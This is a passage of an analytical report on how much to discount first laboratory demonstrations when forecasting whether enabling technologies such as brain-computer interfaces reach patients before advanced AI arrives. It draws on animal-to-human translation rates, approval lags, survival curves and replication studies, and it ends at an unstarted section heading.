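# How far to discount early laboratory demonstrations when forecasting technologies that AI strategies depend on

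## What is a first demonstration, and why would a forecaster discount it?

Some plans for a good outcome from advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most human cognitive work, depend on another technology being ready first. One plan might need brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that read brain activity to control something outside the body and, in some designs, send signals into the brain. Another might need nanomedicine, the medical use of engineered particles or devices about the size of a cell or much smaller. An enabling technology is one that a plan needs but does not itself produce.

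Suppose a laboratory now reports that the enabling technology has worked in mice. The planner has to decide how much this should raise their estimate of the chance that people will be able to use the technology before advanced AI arrives. They should discount the result, because most treatments that work in animals never reach patients and the rest usually take many years. But they should still give it some weight, since nearly everything in medical use today once had a first good result in a laboratory.

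A first demonstration is the first published result showing that a technology does its basic job, usually in animals or a handful of people. *Identifying and understanding factors that affect the translation of therapies* (Lalu, Montroy and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar concept, the "promising therapy". A therapy counts as promising if, before anyone has tried it in humans for the same purpose, it improves some indicator of health in a live animal or its investigators recommend taking it to patients. It can be a drug, a vaccine, an implant, or an old treatment applied to a new disease. The standard is fairly low, because a single experiment in one animal model can meet it and a second laboratory doesn't have to repeat the result.

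The discount is how much a forecaster marks down a laboratory success when estimating the probability that the technology will reach a given stage by a given date. Unless both the stage and the date are specified, the probability has no definite meaning.

### The milestones

Six stages, or milestones, lie along the way from the laboratory to the general public, and each proves something different.

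1. First animal result: the technology can do its basic job in a living body, in one species and under one laboratory's conditions.
2. First human use: surgeons or doctors can put it into a person without immediate disaster, and there is some sign that it functions there.
3. Randomised or pivotal trial: the patients it is meant for do better with it, in large enough numbers that luck is a poor explanation.
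4. Approval: a regulator agrees that for a defined group of users the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks.
5. Routine use: ordinary hospitals can deliver it and somebody will pay for it.
6. Use by healthy people: people with no illness to treat find it worth the risk and the cost, and can lawfully get it.

A first demonstration reaches the first or second milestone, but many press reports and some strategic plans skip ahead to the fifth or sixth.

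Medical researchers have a similar scale, which Lalu and colleagues describe as running from basic research (T0) through human studies (T1 and T2) to clinical practice (T3) and the wider community (T4). They warn that this sequence is a simplification, since real projects often repeat earlier steps. The scale also has no stage for use by healthy people. Medicine has little reason to track such use, but a plan that relies on enhancing the abilities of healthy researchers or officials would need to.

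### What the trials test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new drugs and high-risk medical devices can be sold in the United States, divides the clinical testing of devices into exploratory, pivotal and post-market stages (*Design Considerations for Pivotal Clinical Investigations for Medical Devices*, 2013). These stages are a useful guide to how much weight to give a result in humans.

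Early feasibility studies belong to the exploratory stage. For some new devices, more bench and animal testing would not give the developers the information they need, so doctors try the device in a small number of people to learn about its safety and function (Abel and Upadhye, 2026, *The FDA EFS Program*). The developers can then change the design before they finalize it for a pivotal study, so an early success may come from a version of the device that is never sold.

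In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment or the alternative, which tends to make the groups alike at the start, both in things the investigators measured (age, severity of disease, earlier treatment) and in things they did not think to measure. The people who volunteer for the first dozen brain implants may be unusually determined, live near a leading hospital and get hours of attention from its engineers. If they improve, it is hard to tell without a randomised comparison how much of the improvement the implant caused. According to the FDA guidance, a study may carry bias "of unknown size and direction" where randomisation is impossible.

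A pivotal trial is one whose results are meant to support an application for approval. It is often randomised, but the regulator accepts that some devices do not allow this, and plenty of small randomised trials are not pivotal. A pivotal trial is usually much larger than the studies before it. *Estimated Cost of Developing a Therapeutic Complex Medical Device in the US* (Sertkaya, DeVries and colleagues, 2022) puts the average enrolment at 565 patients, against 42 in a feasibility study. It also normally runs at several hospitals, because a result from one expert centre may depend on the skill of its surgeons.

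Purpose is probably a more important difference than size. Under the guidance, a pivotal study is supposed to show clinical benefit to a specified group "rather than to simply demonstrate how the device functions". A first demonstration shows how the device functions. When a paralysed volunteer moves a cursor by thought, we learn that the BCI reads usable signals. That experiment provides little evidence about whether a few hundred such people would live better with the implant, given the surgery, infections, broken parts and months of recalibration.

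### What approval permits

US law requires "reasonable assurance" that a high-risk device is safe and effective. The regulator judges both for the people the device is intended for, under the conditions on its label, and weighs the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury. A device is effective if it produces clinically significant results in a significant portion of those people.

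Once a device is legally on the market, the U.S. Code's *Practice of medicine* (2024) section lets doctors use it on a patient for any condition or disease, even one not on the label, within a legitimate practitioner-patient relationship. The manufacturer may not promote such unapproved uses, however, and the regulator can still restrict sale and distribution. This freedom may be of little help to a healthy person who wants a better memory, since the section refers to a "condition or disease". Brain surgery that is a reasonable risk for someone who cannot speak is also much harder to justify for someone who can, and the approval rests only on evidence about patients who cannot speak.

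Approval also doesn't guarantee that patients get the device, because insurers and health systems still have to agree to pay for it, as Lalu and colleagues note. Loeb and Richmond (2021) argue in *Turning Neural Prosthetics Into Viable Products* that academic researchers working on devices to replace lost nerve function concentrate on whether a device can work, while investors know that success depends even more on plans for approval, reimbursement, marketing, patents and risk.

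### Failure and delay

A technology can miss a deadline by never reaching the milestone or by reaching it too late. The discount covers both risks, so a forecaster has to estimate each.

*Beware the 'inside view'*, by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, describes a team he led in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year, he asked each member to write down how long the rest would take, and the answers clustered around two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox said about 40% had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He had known this when he wrote down his own guess of about two years. The team finished the book eight years later, but by then the ministry had lost interest, and the book never reached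 the more important milestone of being used.

In symbols, for a milestone and a deadline *T* years away:

P(milestone by *T*) = P(ever reaching it) × P(lag is *T* or less, given that it is reached)

where the lag is the time from the first demonstration to the milestone. An invented example shows what happens to a forecaster who fills in only one of the two factors. A team has an implant working in mice and expects approval in eight years. The forecaster finds records of 100 comparable implants, followed from the same point until the fate of every one was known. Regulators eventually approved 20 of them: 5 within 12 years and 18 within 30 years.

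| What the forecaster corrects for | Chance of approval within 12 years | Chance of approval within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | near 100% | near 100% |
| Failure only, keeping the team's eight-year schedule | 20% | 20% |
| Delay only, assuming eventual success | 25% | 90% |
| Both | 5% | 18% |

With 12 years to go, a forecast that corrects for only failure or only delay is still four or five times too high, even though it looks cautious. Correcting for failure alone gives nearly the right answer with 30 years to go, while correcting for delay alone is as far off as it was at 12 years. So correcting for delay matters most when the deadline is near, as it is in many AI plans.

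Real records include unfinished cases. An implant still without approval after 15 years may be a failure or a slow success. Counting it as a failure makes the technology's chance of success look too low. If it is dropped and only the lags of finished cases are averaged, success looks faster than it is, because the average leaves out the slow successes. Lalu and colleagues plan to use Kaplan-Meier curves, a standard statistical method that counts each unfinished case up to the last date anyone checked on it.

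The two parts can also change independently. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that drug development timelines lengthened in 2025 to match their longest of the past decade while success rates held steady, so a forecaster who tracked only success rates would have missed the slowdown.

Strategists care whether a technology arrives before advanced AI, as well as when it arrives. An implant that comes a year after advanced AI is useless to a plan that needed it beforehand, even if it comes sooner than anyone expected. The deadline is the arrival of advanced AI, and forecasters have to guess that date too. If new evidence suggests that advanced AI will arrive sooner, the technology is less likely to come first, even when nothing in the laboratory has changed.

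### Reference classes and base rates

Fox's second answer drew on a reference class, the set of past cases whose record a forecaster uses to predict a new one. The share of those cases that reached the milestone is the base rate. It gives what Kahneman calls the baseline prediction, the forecast one would make knowing only the category to which the case belongs. The forecaster then adjusts that estimate up or down for the details of the case. Fox ranked the team slightly below average, so its prospects were a little worse than the baseline. Kahneman concedes that the close match between Fox's figures and the outcome was luck, but argues that a well-chosen class generally at least puts the forecast in the right region. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, describes how this approach became a working method, reference class forecasting, through research on inaccurate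 demand forecasts for public works.

The right reference class was fairly obvious for a textbook but seldom is for a new technology. The philosopher Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, points out that the probability of an event can change with how we classify it. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, specify that the problem arises when a case belongs to two classes with different base rates, neither of which contains the other. In an example they borrow, 99% of the crowd at a rodeo got in without paying, but only 10% of the former Boy Scouts there and a third of the Canadians did. Alfred is the only person there who is both a former Boy Scout and a Canadian, so there is no record for the class that fits him best.

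A narrower class resembles the case more closely but contains fewer cases, and a class that matched it in every respect would be empty. Roth and Tolbert show that statistical methods can ease the problem for someone making thousands of predictions at once, but those methods do not settle an individual prediction, such as a forecast about one new kind of implant.

The choice can change the answer a great deal. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) reports that 6.7% of drug programmes entering their first phase of human trials go on to approval. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that 29.2% of high-risk therapeutic devices entering a feasibility study are eventually approved, about eight years after the study starts. The device figure may be too high, because it assumes that every completed pivotal study leads to an application, but the gap between drugs and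 devices is still wide. Drug approval rates also differ by organ, at 5.3% in neurology and 19.1% in diseases of the blood.

A first demonstration usually concerns a new principle rather than a variant of a proven one. Makers of an approved device can often bring out newer models by a cheaper route, and Sertkaya and colleagues exclude those modifications from their estimate. Chancellor remarks that a drug industry pursuing only success would develop only "me-too" products, which closely resemble existing ones. The success rate of a class that mixes variants with new principles will probably overstate the new principles' chances.

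In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman advises looking at more than one reference class and thinking harder if they lead to different forecasts. For a brain implant, the record of devices suggests a chance of success more than five times as high as the record of drugs for the nervous system does. How much weight each record deserves depends on why the drugs failed. If they failed because brain diseases are poorly understood and hard to reproduce in animals, an implant for the same diseases faces much of the same difficulty. If they failed because the chemicals never reached the right cells or poisoned the liver, an implant may avoid those problems, though it has its own risks, such as surgery and scarring.

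## How often do results in animals reach patients, and how long does it take?

The records for drugs and devices both begin with the first human trials. A result in mice comes a step earlier, and fewer researchers have counted what happens from there. One broad count is *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024), an umbrella review, meaning a review of other reviews. It includes 122 systematic reviews, which collect studies by a stated method, on whether treatments for some disease had moved from animals to people. These covered 54 diseases and 367 treatments. Any kind of treatment could qualify, including drugs, surgery, diets and stimulation of the brain or nerves.

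For each treatment, two reviewers looked up the first animal study, the first human study and the first randomised trial. They counted a treatment as approved if the FDA had approved it or if British or Swiss medical guidelines recommended it.

Of the 281 treatments that had at least ten years to progress after scientists first tried them in animals, half reached some kind of human study, 40% reached a randomised trial and 5% reached approval. These main rates exclude newer treatments, which have had little time to advance. Including them lowers the rates to 45%, 36% and 4%.

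| Field | Treatments | Any human study | Randomised trial | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fields | 281 | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| Circulatory disease, including stroke | 166 | 34% | 29% | 1% |
| Mental health | 16 | 50% | 31% | 0% |
| Muscles, bones and joints | 13 | 100% | 62% | 15% |
| Cancer | 15 | 73% | 47% | 20% |
| All fields except circulatory (by subtraction) | 115 | about 73% | about 56% | about 10% |

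The last row is not in the paper. Circulatory disease supplies 59% of the treatments, in part because a single review of cardiac arrest covered 190 drugs. The 5% therefore mostly reflects treatments for heart conditions and stroke. Outside that field, about one treatment in ten was approved.

The differences between the smaller fields are much less certain. Cancer's 20% is three treatments out of 15, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 45% (95% Wilson interval).

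For plans that depend on BCIs, the most relevant rate is the one for the nervous system. The paper's text doesn't give a rate for neurology alone. Subtracting the four fields in the table leaves 71 treatments, which cover neurological diseases other than stroke and everything else, such as skin, lung and digestive disease. If each treatment belongs to only one field, six to eight of the 71 won approval, or 8% to 11%. The rate for neurology alone could be well above or below that. Multiple sclerosis is one of the conditions with the most treatments in the review, and it has approved drugs that animal research helped develop, but the success of those drugs is weak evidence about an implant that reads brain signals.

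The 5% may be too high or too low. Ineichen and colleagues point out that researchers may be more likely to review translation in fields where something has already translated, which would make the rate too high. But the count follows each treatment from its first animal study, whatever the result, so the 367 include some that never did well in animals. That makes the rate too low for a planner who already has a good result in mice.

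For 49 of the 367 treatments, the first animal study appeared after the first clinical trial. Excluding them lowers the share of treatments that went from animals into people from 45% to 36%, or about 116 of 318.

People also have to choose which treatments to test in humans, and their choices may have little to do with how good the animal results were. Ioannidis (2006), in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, describes a comparison of 1,026 stroke treatments. Those later tested in humans had reduced brain damage in animals by about as much as the rest.

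The lack of an approval also doesn't prove that the animal result was wrong. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis of animal research and approval of therapies*, the geneticist Robin Lovell-Badge notes that a newer treatment may overtake one still in trials, or the cost of trials and approval may stop its development. A plan that needs the technology in use is affected the same way whatever the reason.

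### The 86% concordance

Ineichen and colleagues also report an 86% "concordance" between positive results in animal and clinical studies, the figure most likely to mislead a forecaster. Fierce Biotech's *Despite high concordance and initial translation, why do animal studies rarely lead* reported that positive outcomes in animals matched positive outcomes in humans "about 86% of the time". Lluís Montoliu, a Spanish biotechnology researcher, read the figure much the same way in his comment for the Science Media Centre. That reading implies that a treatment that works in mice has an 86% chance of working in people.

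The calculation was different. The team took 62 treatments with at least five published animal studies each and counted how many studies of each kind had come out positive:

- 1,181 of 1,496 animal studies, or 79%
- 317 of 515 clinical studies, or 62%
- 111 of 220 randomised trials, or 50%

For each treatment, they compared the share of clinical studies that were positive with the share of animal studies that were positive, and the pooled ratio was 0.86. The methods describe the ratio as animal over clinical, but only clinical over animal gives a number below 1 here. Dividing the overall shares, 62% by 79%, gives 0.78.

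This procedure doesn't pair particular mouse results with what later happened in people. Suppose treatment A succeeds in 90% of its animal studies and 45% of its clinical studies, while treatment B does the reverse. Their ratios of clinical to animal success are 0.5 and 2. Statisticians normally pool such ratios on a logarithmic scale, where these two cancel, so with equal weights the pooled ratio is 1. That looks like perfect concordance, even though animal results were a poor guide to clinical results for both treatments. A treatment that fails in 80% of its animal studies and 80% of its clinical studies also has a ratio of 1.

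A forecaster needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of treatments effective in animals that also worked in people. *Animal to human translation* (Leenaars, Kouwenaar and colleagues, 2019) gathered 121 papers that compared animal and human results and found reported success rates from 0% to 100%. Some of the spread comes from the choice of statistic. In one set of predictions from rats and dogs, 74% were correct overall, but the positive predictive value was 68% and the negative predictive value 79%.

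The ratio for neurological treatments, 0.99, shows how wrong the 86% reading can be. If that ratio were a probability, almost every brain treatment that worked in mice would work in people, but by Chancellor's figures, 5.3% of the neurology drugs that enter human trials are approved. There may also be a misprint, because the confidence interval for the 0.99 runs from 0.66 to 1.06, which is lopsided, unlike the paper's other intervals.

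The raw shares are more informative than the ratio. The proportion of positive studies falls from 79% in animals to 62% in clinical studies of all kinds and 50% in randomised trials. Even these figures may be too high, because the reviewers took each clinical study's outcome from its authors' conclusions. Ineichen and colleagues suspect that weak designs inflate the results of both the animal studies and the early human ones. If so, the two sometimes agree because both are wrong, and a small encouraging study in patients adds less to an encouraging study in mice than it seems to.

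### Injuries in rodents

*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026) covers a narrower field and uses a stricter definition of success. It includes 1,257 studies, published between 1990 and 2010, of treatments for sudden injuries in rats, mice, guinea pigs, hamsters and rabbits. None of the treatments was in routine use when the study came out. The field is closer to neural implants than most of medicine is, since spinal cord injury accounts for 21% of the studies and traumatic brain injury for another 11%. The publication dates leave at least 15 years for the treatments to progress.

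Human trials for the same or a related use followed 251 of the studies (20%). From these, the team identified 100 distinct treatments, 83 of them drugs, whose outcomes in people they could classify. Only three of the 83 drugs (3.6%) won approval as novel treatments for the injury on which researchers had tested them in animals. The confidence interval is wide, from 1.2% to 10.1%, because so few drugs succeeded.

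The paper contrasts the 3.6%, as the "true" rate, with the 20%, but the 20% is a share of studies and the 3.6% is a share of drugs. Erythropoietin, a hormone that stimulates red blood cell production, appears in 17 of the studies, so it counts 17 times in the 20% figure and once in the 3.6% figure. Multiplying the two to get 0.7% would therefore be a mistake.

All 83 drugs behind the 3.6% had already reached human trials. The chance that a drug succeeds after a first result in rodents must be lower, but the paper does not show by how much. Calculating it would require counting every distinct drug in the 1,257 studies, including those never given to a patient.

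A looser definition gives a very different answer:

| What counts as success among the 83 drugs | Drugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approval as a novel treatment for the tested injury | 3 | 3.6% |
| Also approvals for that injury with some reservation, such as an earlier drug of the same class | 7 | 8.4% |
| Also approvals only in particular countries, without US or European approval | 12 | 14.5% |
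| Also approvals for a different disease | 41 | 49.4% |

Which row matters depends on the plan. A drug developer may accept approval for another disease, but a strategy that needs an implant to improve memory gains little if the implant reaches the market as a treatment for tremor. The narrower definitions are therefore usually the relevant ones.

None of the 17 other treatments, ten devices and seven physical interventions such as cooling the body or giving oxygen under pressure, succeeded by the strict definition. By the interval method the paper uses elsewhere, zero successes out of 17 is compatible with a true rate as high as 18%. The result is still hard to reconcile with the 29% approval rate that Sertkaya and colleagues estimated for high-risk devices entering a feasibility study. If each of the ten devices had had a 29% chance of success, the chance that none would succeed was only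 about 3%. The most likely explanation is that the two groups differ, since Sertkaya's devices were far enough along for a company to pay for a feasibility study for a planned product, while Entwistle's came from published rodent experiments. A planner whose technology exists only as a published animal result should therefore be cautious about using the 29% rate.

In this sample, treatments with more animal evidence were not much more likely to succeed in people. The four treatments whose animal studies most often led to trials were minocycline (an antibiotic), cooling, erythropoietin and progesterone, and all four failed or gave inconclusive results in people. Progesterone for brain injury failed in two trials, with 882 and 1,195 patients.

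Six of the seven approved drugs in the second row of the table later raised what the team calls major safety concerns. The worst case was growth hormone, which researchers had tested in animals as a treatment for burns. In a trial of 532 adults in intensive care, 44% of those who received it died, compared with 18% of the others. However, the team defined major concerns broadly, so a later warning or restriction from a regulator was enough. It also added this part of the analysis after writing its protocol.

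Researchers at the Pebble Institute and Pebble Biotechnology Laboratories in Manchester wrote the paper. They argue that anyone who proposes more small-rodent studies of injury treatments must now justify them. Their counts are more useful than their slogan of 3.6% "not 20%", and they publish how they classified all 100 treatments, so others can check their judgements.

### Older counts of promising results

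Two earlier studies addressed the same question by starting with the most promising results. In one of them, *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003) searched six leading basic science journals from 1979 to 1983 and found 101 articles that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. By October 2002, 27 of the technologies had been tested in at least one published randomised trial, and 19 had a favourable result in at least one. Five were licensed for clinical use, and doctors used only one of those widely.

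Of the findings confidently presented in top journals as having a medical use, about 5% had led to an approved product and 1% to routine use after some twenty years. Ordinary results probably did worse. Technologies moved into clinical testing about eight times as fast when an author of the original article worked in industry, although the confidence interval runs from three to 19 times. Companies may not speed things up that much, since they may simply join projects that were already close to a product.

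Hackam and Redelmeier (2006) followed up the 76 animal studies published from 1980 to 2000 in the seven leading journals that had each been cited more than 500 times (*Bias During the Evaluation of Animal Studies?*). Human randomised trials replicated 37% of the results and contradicted 18%, and the other 45% had not been tested in people (*Prof Benchie and Dr Athena*). In *Can Animal Models of Disease Reliably Inform Human Studies?*, van der Worp, Howells and colleagues (2010) report that about a tenth of the treatments were later approved. They add that the typical study in this group had 889 citations and that less famous work probably translates to humans less often.

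Hackam's figures also give a rough estimate of the number that people mistake the 86% for. Among the famous results that got a randomised test, about two-thirds held up (37 for every 18 that did not). That is quite encouraging for the biology. But nearly half of the famous results got no such test, those that did were probably more promising to begin with, and far fewer than two-thirds became approved treatments.

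The counts agree more closely on the step from human testing to approval than their headline figures suggest. In Ineichen's data, about one in ten of the treatments that reached any human study went on to approval. Entwistle's figures for the tested injury are 3.6% and 8.4%, and Chancellor's rate for drug programmes entering trials is 6.7%. The counts differ most on the earlier step, from animals to a first trial, because that rate depends on how the researchers chose their starting list.

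### How long the successes took

Ineichen and colleagues report that, for treatments that reached each stage, the median time from the first animal study was 5 years to any human study, 7 years to a randomised trial and 10 years to approval. Each median leaves out the treatments that had not reached that stage, so the 10-year figure does not mean that an implant that works in mice today has an even chance of approval within ten years.

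A survival curve accounts for the unfinished cases, which statisticians call censored. They devised the method to study deaths, but here "survival" means not yet being approved.

In an invented set of ten implants, regulators approve three of them at 6, 10 and 16 years after their first animal results. The other seven are still unapproved when last checked, at 4, 8, 8, 12, 20, 20 and 20 years. For each approval year, the Kaplan-Meier method calculates the fraction of implants still under observation that pass that year without approval. It then multiplies these fractions together.

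| Year | Implants still under observation | Approvals | Fraction still waiting afterwards | Running product | Estimated share approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 0.89 | 11% |
| 10 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.74 | 26% |
| 16 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.56 | 44% |

The implant last seen in year 4 drops out before the first row because nobody knows what happened to it afterwards. The two last seen in year 8 count in the first row but not the second.

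The estimated chance of approval is 26% by year 10 and still below 50% after 20 years. A forecaster who looked only at the three successes would find a median lag of 10 years and expect approval too soon.

The method assumes that implants that can no longer be tracked have the same prospects as those that remain. This is often false in medicine, because companies rarely announce that they have abandoned a product. If the developers of the two implants last seen in year 8 had abandoned them, those implants should stay in the denominator as cases that will never succeed, and the estimated share approved by year 16 would fall from 44% to 35%.

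Ineichen's data show the same pattern as the invented set. Only 45% of the 367 treatments reached a human study, so the team could not give a median time for the whole group. The figures of 5, 7 and 10 years come from a separate analysis of the treatments that succeeded.

The approval figure is also by far the least certain of the three. It is based on 14 approvals, too few to set an upper limit on its confidence interval, which starts at 4 years. The slowest approval took 34 years.

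These medians are probably too short, even for treatments that succeed. Half of the treatments had their first animal study 15 years or less before the review that included them. A treatment first studied in animals 12 years before its review would count as a success if it took ten years, but not if it needed twenty, so fast successes are over-represented.

The gap between the median time to a first randomised trial (7 years) and the median time to approval (10 years) doesn't show that approval typically comes three years after the trial. The first median covers 132 treatments and the second covers 14, which may have moved quickly from the start.

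A long wait for human testing is usually a bad sign. In the 2003 study of 101 promising articles, technologies without a published human study after 10 to 12 years were unlikely ever to get one, although one of the treatments Ineichen examined had its first clinical study after 44 years. A technology that worked in mice fifteen years ago but has not reached a patient therefore usually deserves a lower estimate than a new one, even though it has had more time to mature.

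### Why other studies report 17 or 24 years

People who write about medical research often state that it takes 17 years for a discovery to reach practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, traced the figure through 23 papers on time lags and found that it answers several different questions:

- Balas and Boren measured from original research to use in practice. They got 17 years by adding up stages from separate studies.
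- Grant and colleagues looked at advances in the care of newborn babies and followed citations back through four generations of papers. The total ranged from 13 to 21 years, and three of the advances took 17.
- Wratschko gave 10 to 17 years from drug discovery to sale, so here 17 is the upper end of a range.

The 17-year estimate is particularly uncertain. It adds up several stages, one of which had a published range of 6 to 13 years, and Morris and colleagues found that accounting for this range could raise the total to 23 years. They also wonder whether so many studies arrive at similar numbers because citation indexes and people's memories do not go back far enough to capture longer lags.

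Estimates of how long a drug takes to reach patients can differ by decades without contradicting each other, because they count from different starting points. Studies have found that drugs took about 7.5 years on average from the first clinical testing to US approval, and 11.5 years from the first synthesis of the chemical. From the scientific discovery that made the drug possible to its arrival on the market, the average was 28 years and the longest case took 67.

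The figure of 24 years comes from a 2008 paper in *Science* by Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues, which Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research* quotes at length. They looked at treatments reported as effective in studies that were published between 1990 and 2004 and cited more than 1,000 times. For each treatment, they measured the time from when someone first described, isolated or patented the substance to the highly cited study, not to approval. The starting point may be long before anyone thought of giving the substance to a sick animal. The median was 24 years, and the middle half of the cases ranged from 14 to 44.

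Much of that lag comes from treatments that later proved disappointing. The median was 44 years when later research contradicted the famous claim or found a smaller effect, compared with about 17 years when the claim stood. The disappointing treatments included vitamin E and oestrogens, which had been available for decades before anyone made large claims for their effect on survival. The 44-year figure therefore mostly reflects the age of the substances and is a poor guide to how long it takes to develop something new.

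The share of findings that reach a trial and the time that translation takes were measured on different groups of treatments. About a quarter of the promising findings in the cohort of 101 articles reached a trial. The median of 24 years comes from treatments already famous enough to collect a thousand citations. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* (Weber, 2013) combines the two figures, as if the 24 years applied to the findings in the cohort that translated.

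Ineichen's lags start at the right point for a forecast from a first demonstration in animals, but the sample is wrong for that purpose because it includes only successes. The 17-year and 24-year lags mostly start at other milestones. A forecaster can combine any of these lags with the matching success rate, but should not take a rate from one row below and a lag from another without checking that both start and stop at the same milestones. The combined forecast later in the report is the place for that step.

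| Source | Denominator | Rate | Lag | Likely bias for a first good result in animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ineichen and colleagues | 281 treatments, at least 10 years after the first animal study; lags cover successes only | 50% any human study, 40% randomised trial, 5% approval | Medians of 5, 7 and 10 years | Rate uncertain: the choice of reviews raises it, and failures in animals and the many circulatory treatments lower it. Lags too short |
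| Entwistle and colleagues, studies | 1,257 rodent injury studies | 20% followed by human trials | Not measured | Unclear: treatments with many studies dominate |
| Entwistle and colleagues, drugs | 83 drugs already in human trials | 3.6% approved as novel treatments for the tested injury | Not measured | Too high, because drugs that never reached trials are missing |
| Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2003) | 101 highly promising articles | 27% randomised trial, 5% licensed, 1% in wide use | About 20 years of follow-up | Too high for ordinary results; misses successes after 2002 |
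| Hackam and Redelmeier, in van der Worp and colleagues | 76 animal studies with over 500 citations each | About one-third replicated in randomised trials, one-tenth approved | Not measured | Too high, because the results were famous |
| Several studies in Morris and colleagues | Mostly treatments that reached practice or sale | None | 17 years | Mixed: the starting points differ, and failures are missing |
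| 2008 *Science* paper, in Science-Based Medicine | Treatments with a clinical study cited over 1,000 times | None | Median of 24 years | Probably too long, because the clock starts when the substance is first described |

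## Why do results in mice so often fail in people?

A treatment that looked good in mice may never have worked as well as the paper reported, or it may have worked for reasons that don't hold in patients. A forecaster can often tell from the first paper whether its result is likely to be exaggerated, but can less easily tell whether results in mice predict results in patients, because that depends on evidence about people.

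### Overstated effects

Laboratories test many treatments, and the most striking results are the most likely to reach leading journals and the news. Every result combines a real effect with some luck, and luck has usually inflated the most striking ones. When somebody repeats the experiment, the luck doesn't carry over, so the effect shrinks.

In an invented example, 100 laboratories each test a different stroke treatment in rats and measure how much it reduces brain damage. The true effects average zero, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so some treatments help and about as many do harm. Each laboratory uses only a few rats, which adds a random error with a standard deviation of 15 points. The share of the variation between results that reflects real differences between treatments is

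10² / (10² + 15²) = 100 / 325 = 0.31

On average, the best of the 100 results will be a 45-point reduction in damage. The best guess at that treatment's true effect is 0.31 × 45, or about 14 points. Using four times as many rats would halve the random error:

| | Few rats | Four times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Random error (standard deviation) | 15 points | 7.5 points |
| Share of the variation that is real | 31% | 64% |
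| Best of 100 results, on average | 45 points | 31 points |
| True effect of that treatment, on average | 14 points | 20 points |

The larger experiments have a weaker headline result, even though they identify a better treatment. Nobody in the example has cheated or made a mistake. A forecaster can find the number of animals and the size of the error in the first paper, but won't find the 99 other treatments there.

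The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology measured this shrinkage in real laboratories. It set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers published from 2010 to 2012, but completed only 50, from 23 papers. One obstacle was missing information. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) report in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* that the data needed to calculate effect sizes were publicly accessible for only four of the 193 experiments.

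A companion paper, *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021), reports the results. For the 97 positive effects that the team could compare numerically, the median size was 2.96 standard deviations in the original experiments and 0.43 in the repeats, a fall of 85%. A standard deviation is the typical spread between one animal or cell sample and another. In 43% of cases, the repeat was statistically significant in the same direction as the original, compared with about 87% expected if the originals were accurate. For experiments on live animals, only 12% of repeats (three out of 25) met that standard.

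Effects in animals shrank by about as much as those in cells (84% in animals, 78% in cells), but they were smaller to begin with, so fewer remained significant. Effects that were larger in the original studies tended to be larger in the repeats too, with a correlation of 0.47. A forecaster should therefore discount a striking result heavily but still give it some weight.

Those papers were famous, but a project in Brazil repeated experiments from more ordinary ones. Each experiment used one of three common methods: a test of cell survival, a measure of gene activity, or a maze that tests anxiety in rodents. Up to three laboratories repeated each experiment without knowing the original result. eLife's *Reproducibility*, an interview with the organisers, discusses their first figures, from April 2025. Based on 97 valid repeats of 47 experiments, the success rate was between 15% and 45%, depending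 on which of five criteria was used. The team later found errors in its data, and the corrected range is 20% to 44%.

The Brazilian laboratories also disagreed with one another, although none had a stake in the answer. The organisers think some of the failures happened because the methods were difficult. A first demonstration may likewise depend on skills that one laboratory has but its paper doesn't convey.

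Errington and colleagues describe two older replication efforts that concern the nervous system more directly. The ALS Therapy Development Institute retested more than 100 potential drugs for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, in a mouse model where earlier work had found benefits, and none worked. Eight of those compounds had also failed in clinical trials involving thousands of people. In a programme that repeated 12 spinal cord injury studies, only two results were clearly reproduced, one with a much weaker effect than before and the other only under narrow conditions.

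### Weak experiments

Making an experiment larger reduces the effect of chance but does not remove bias. If a researcher takes rats from a cage by hand and treats the first ten, the treated group may contain the slowest animals, because they are the easiest to catch. Randomisation prevents this. If the person who scores a rat's limp knows that it got the drug, their hope that the drug works can affect the score. Blinding prevents this by hiding each animal's group from the assessor.

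Most of the rodent injury studies that Entwistle and colleagues reviewed did not show that they had taken these precautions. The reviewers judged randomisation adequate in 18% of the studies and blinding of the assessors adequate in 34%. They marked most of the rest "unclear" (72% and 58%), which usually means the paper gave too little detail. Some of those laboratories may have randomised properly without describing it, but a forecaster cannot tell which ones did.

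Entwistle and colleagues argue that standards have barely improved since 2010, though the Danish survey they cite found some improvement in reporting. Between 2009 and 2018, the share of animal studies reporting randomisation rose from 24% to 41%, and the share reporting blinded assessment from 24% to 38%, but at most 6% explained how they had randomised. A later analysis of experiments published in 2022 found that no more than 2.5% used valid, unbiased designs.

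Better experiments can give smaller effects. Ineichen and colleagues describe a virus engineered to attack cancer that shrank 80% to 100% of tumours in animals but at most 24% in people. The more rigorous studies of the virus found smaller effects. Weak design is the easiest cause of failure to check in a first paper, because the team should state in the methods section who assigned the animals, who scored them and how it chose the sample size. For the 15 animal experiments in the cancer project, none of the original papers reported blinding or a sample size calculated in advance, and only one reported randomisation.

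### Animals unlike the patients

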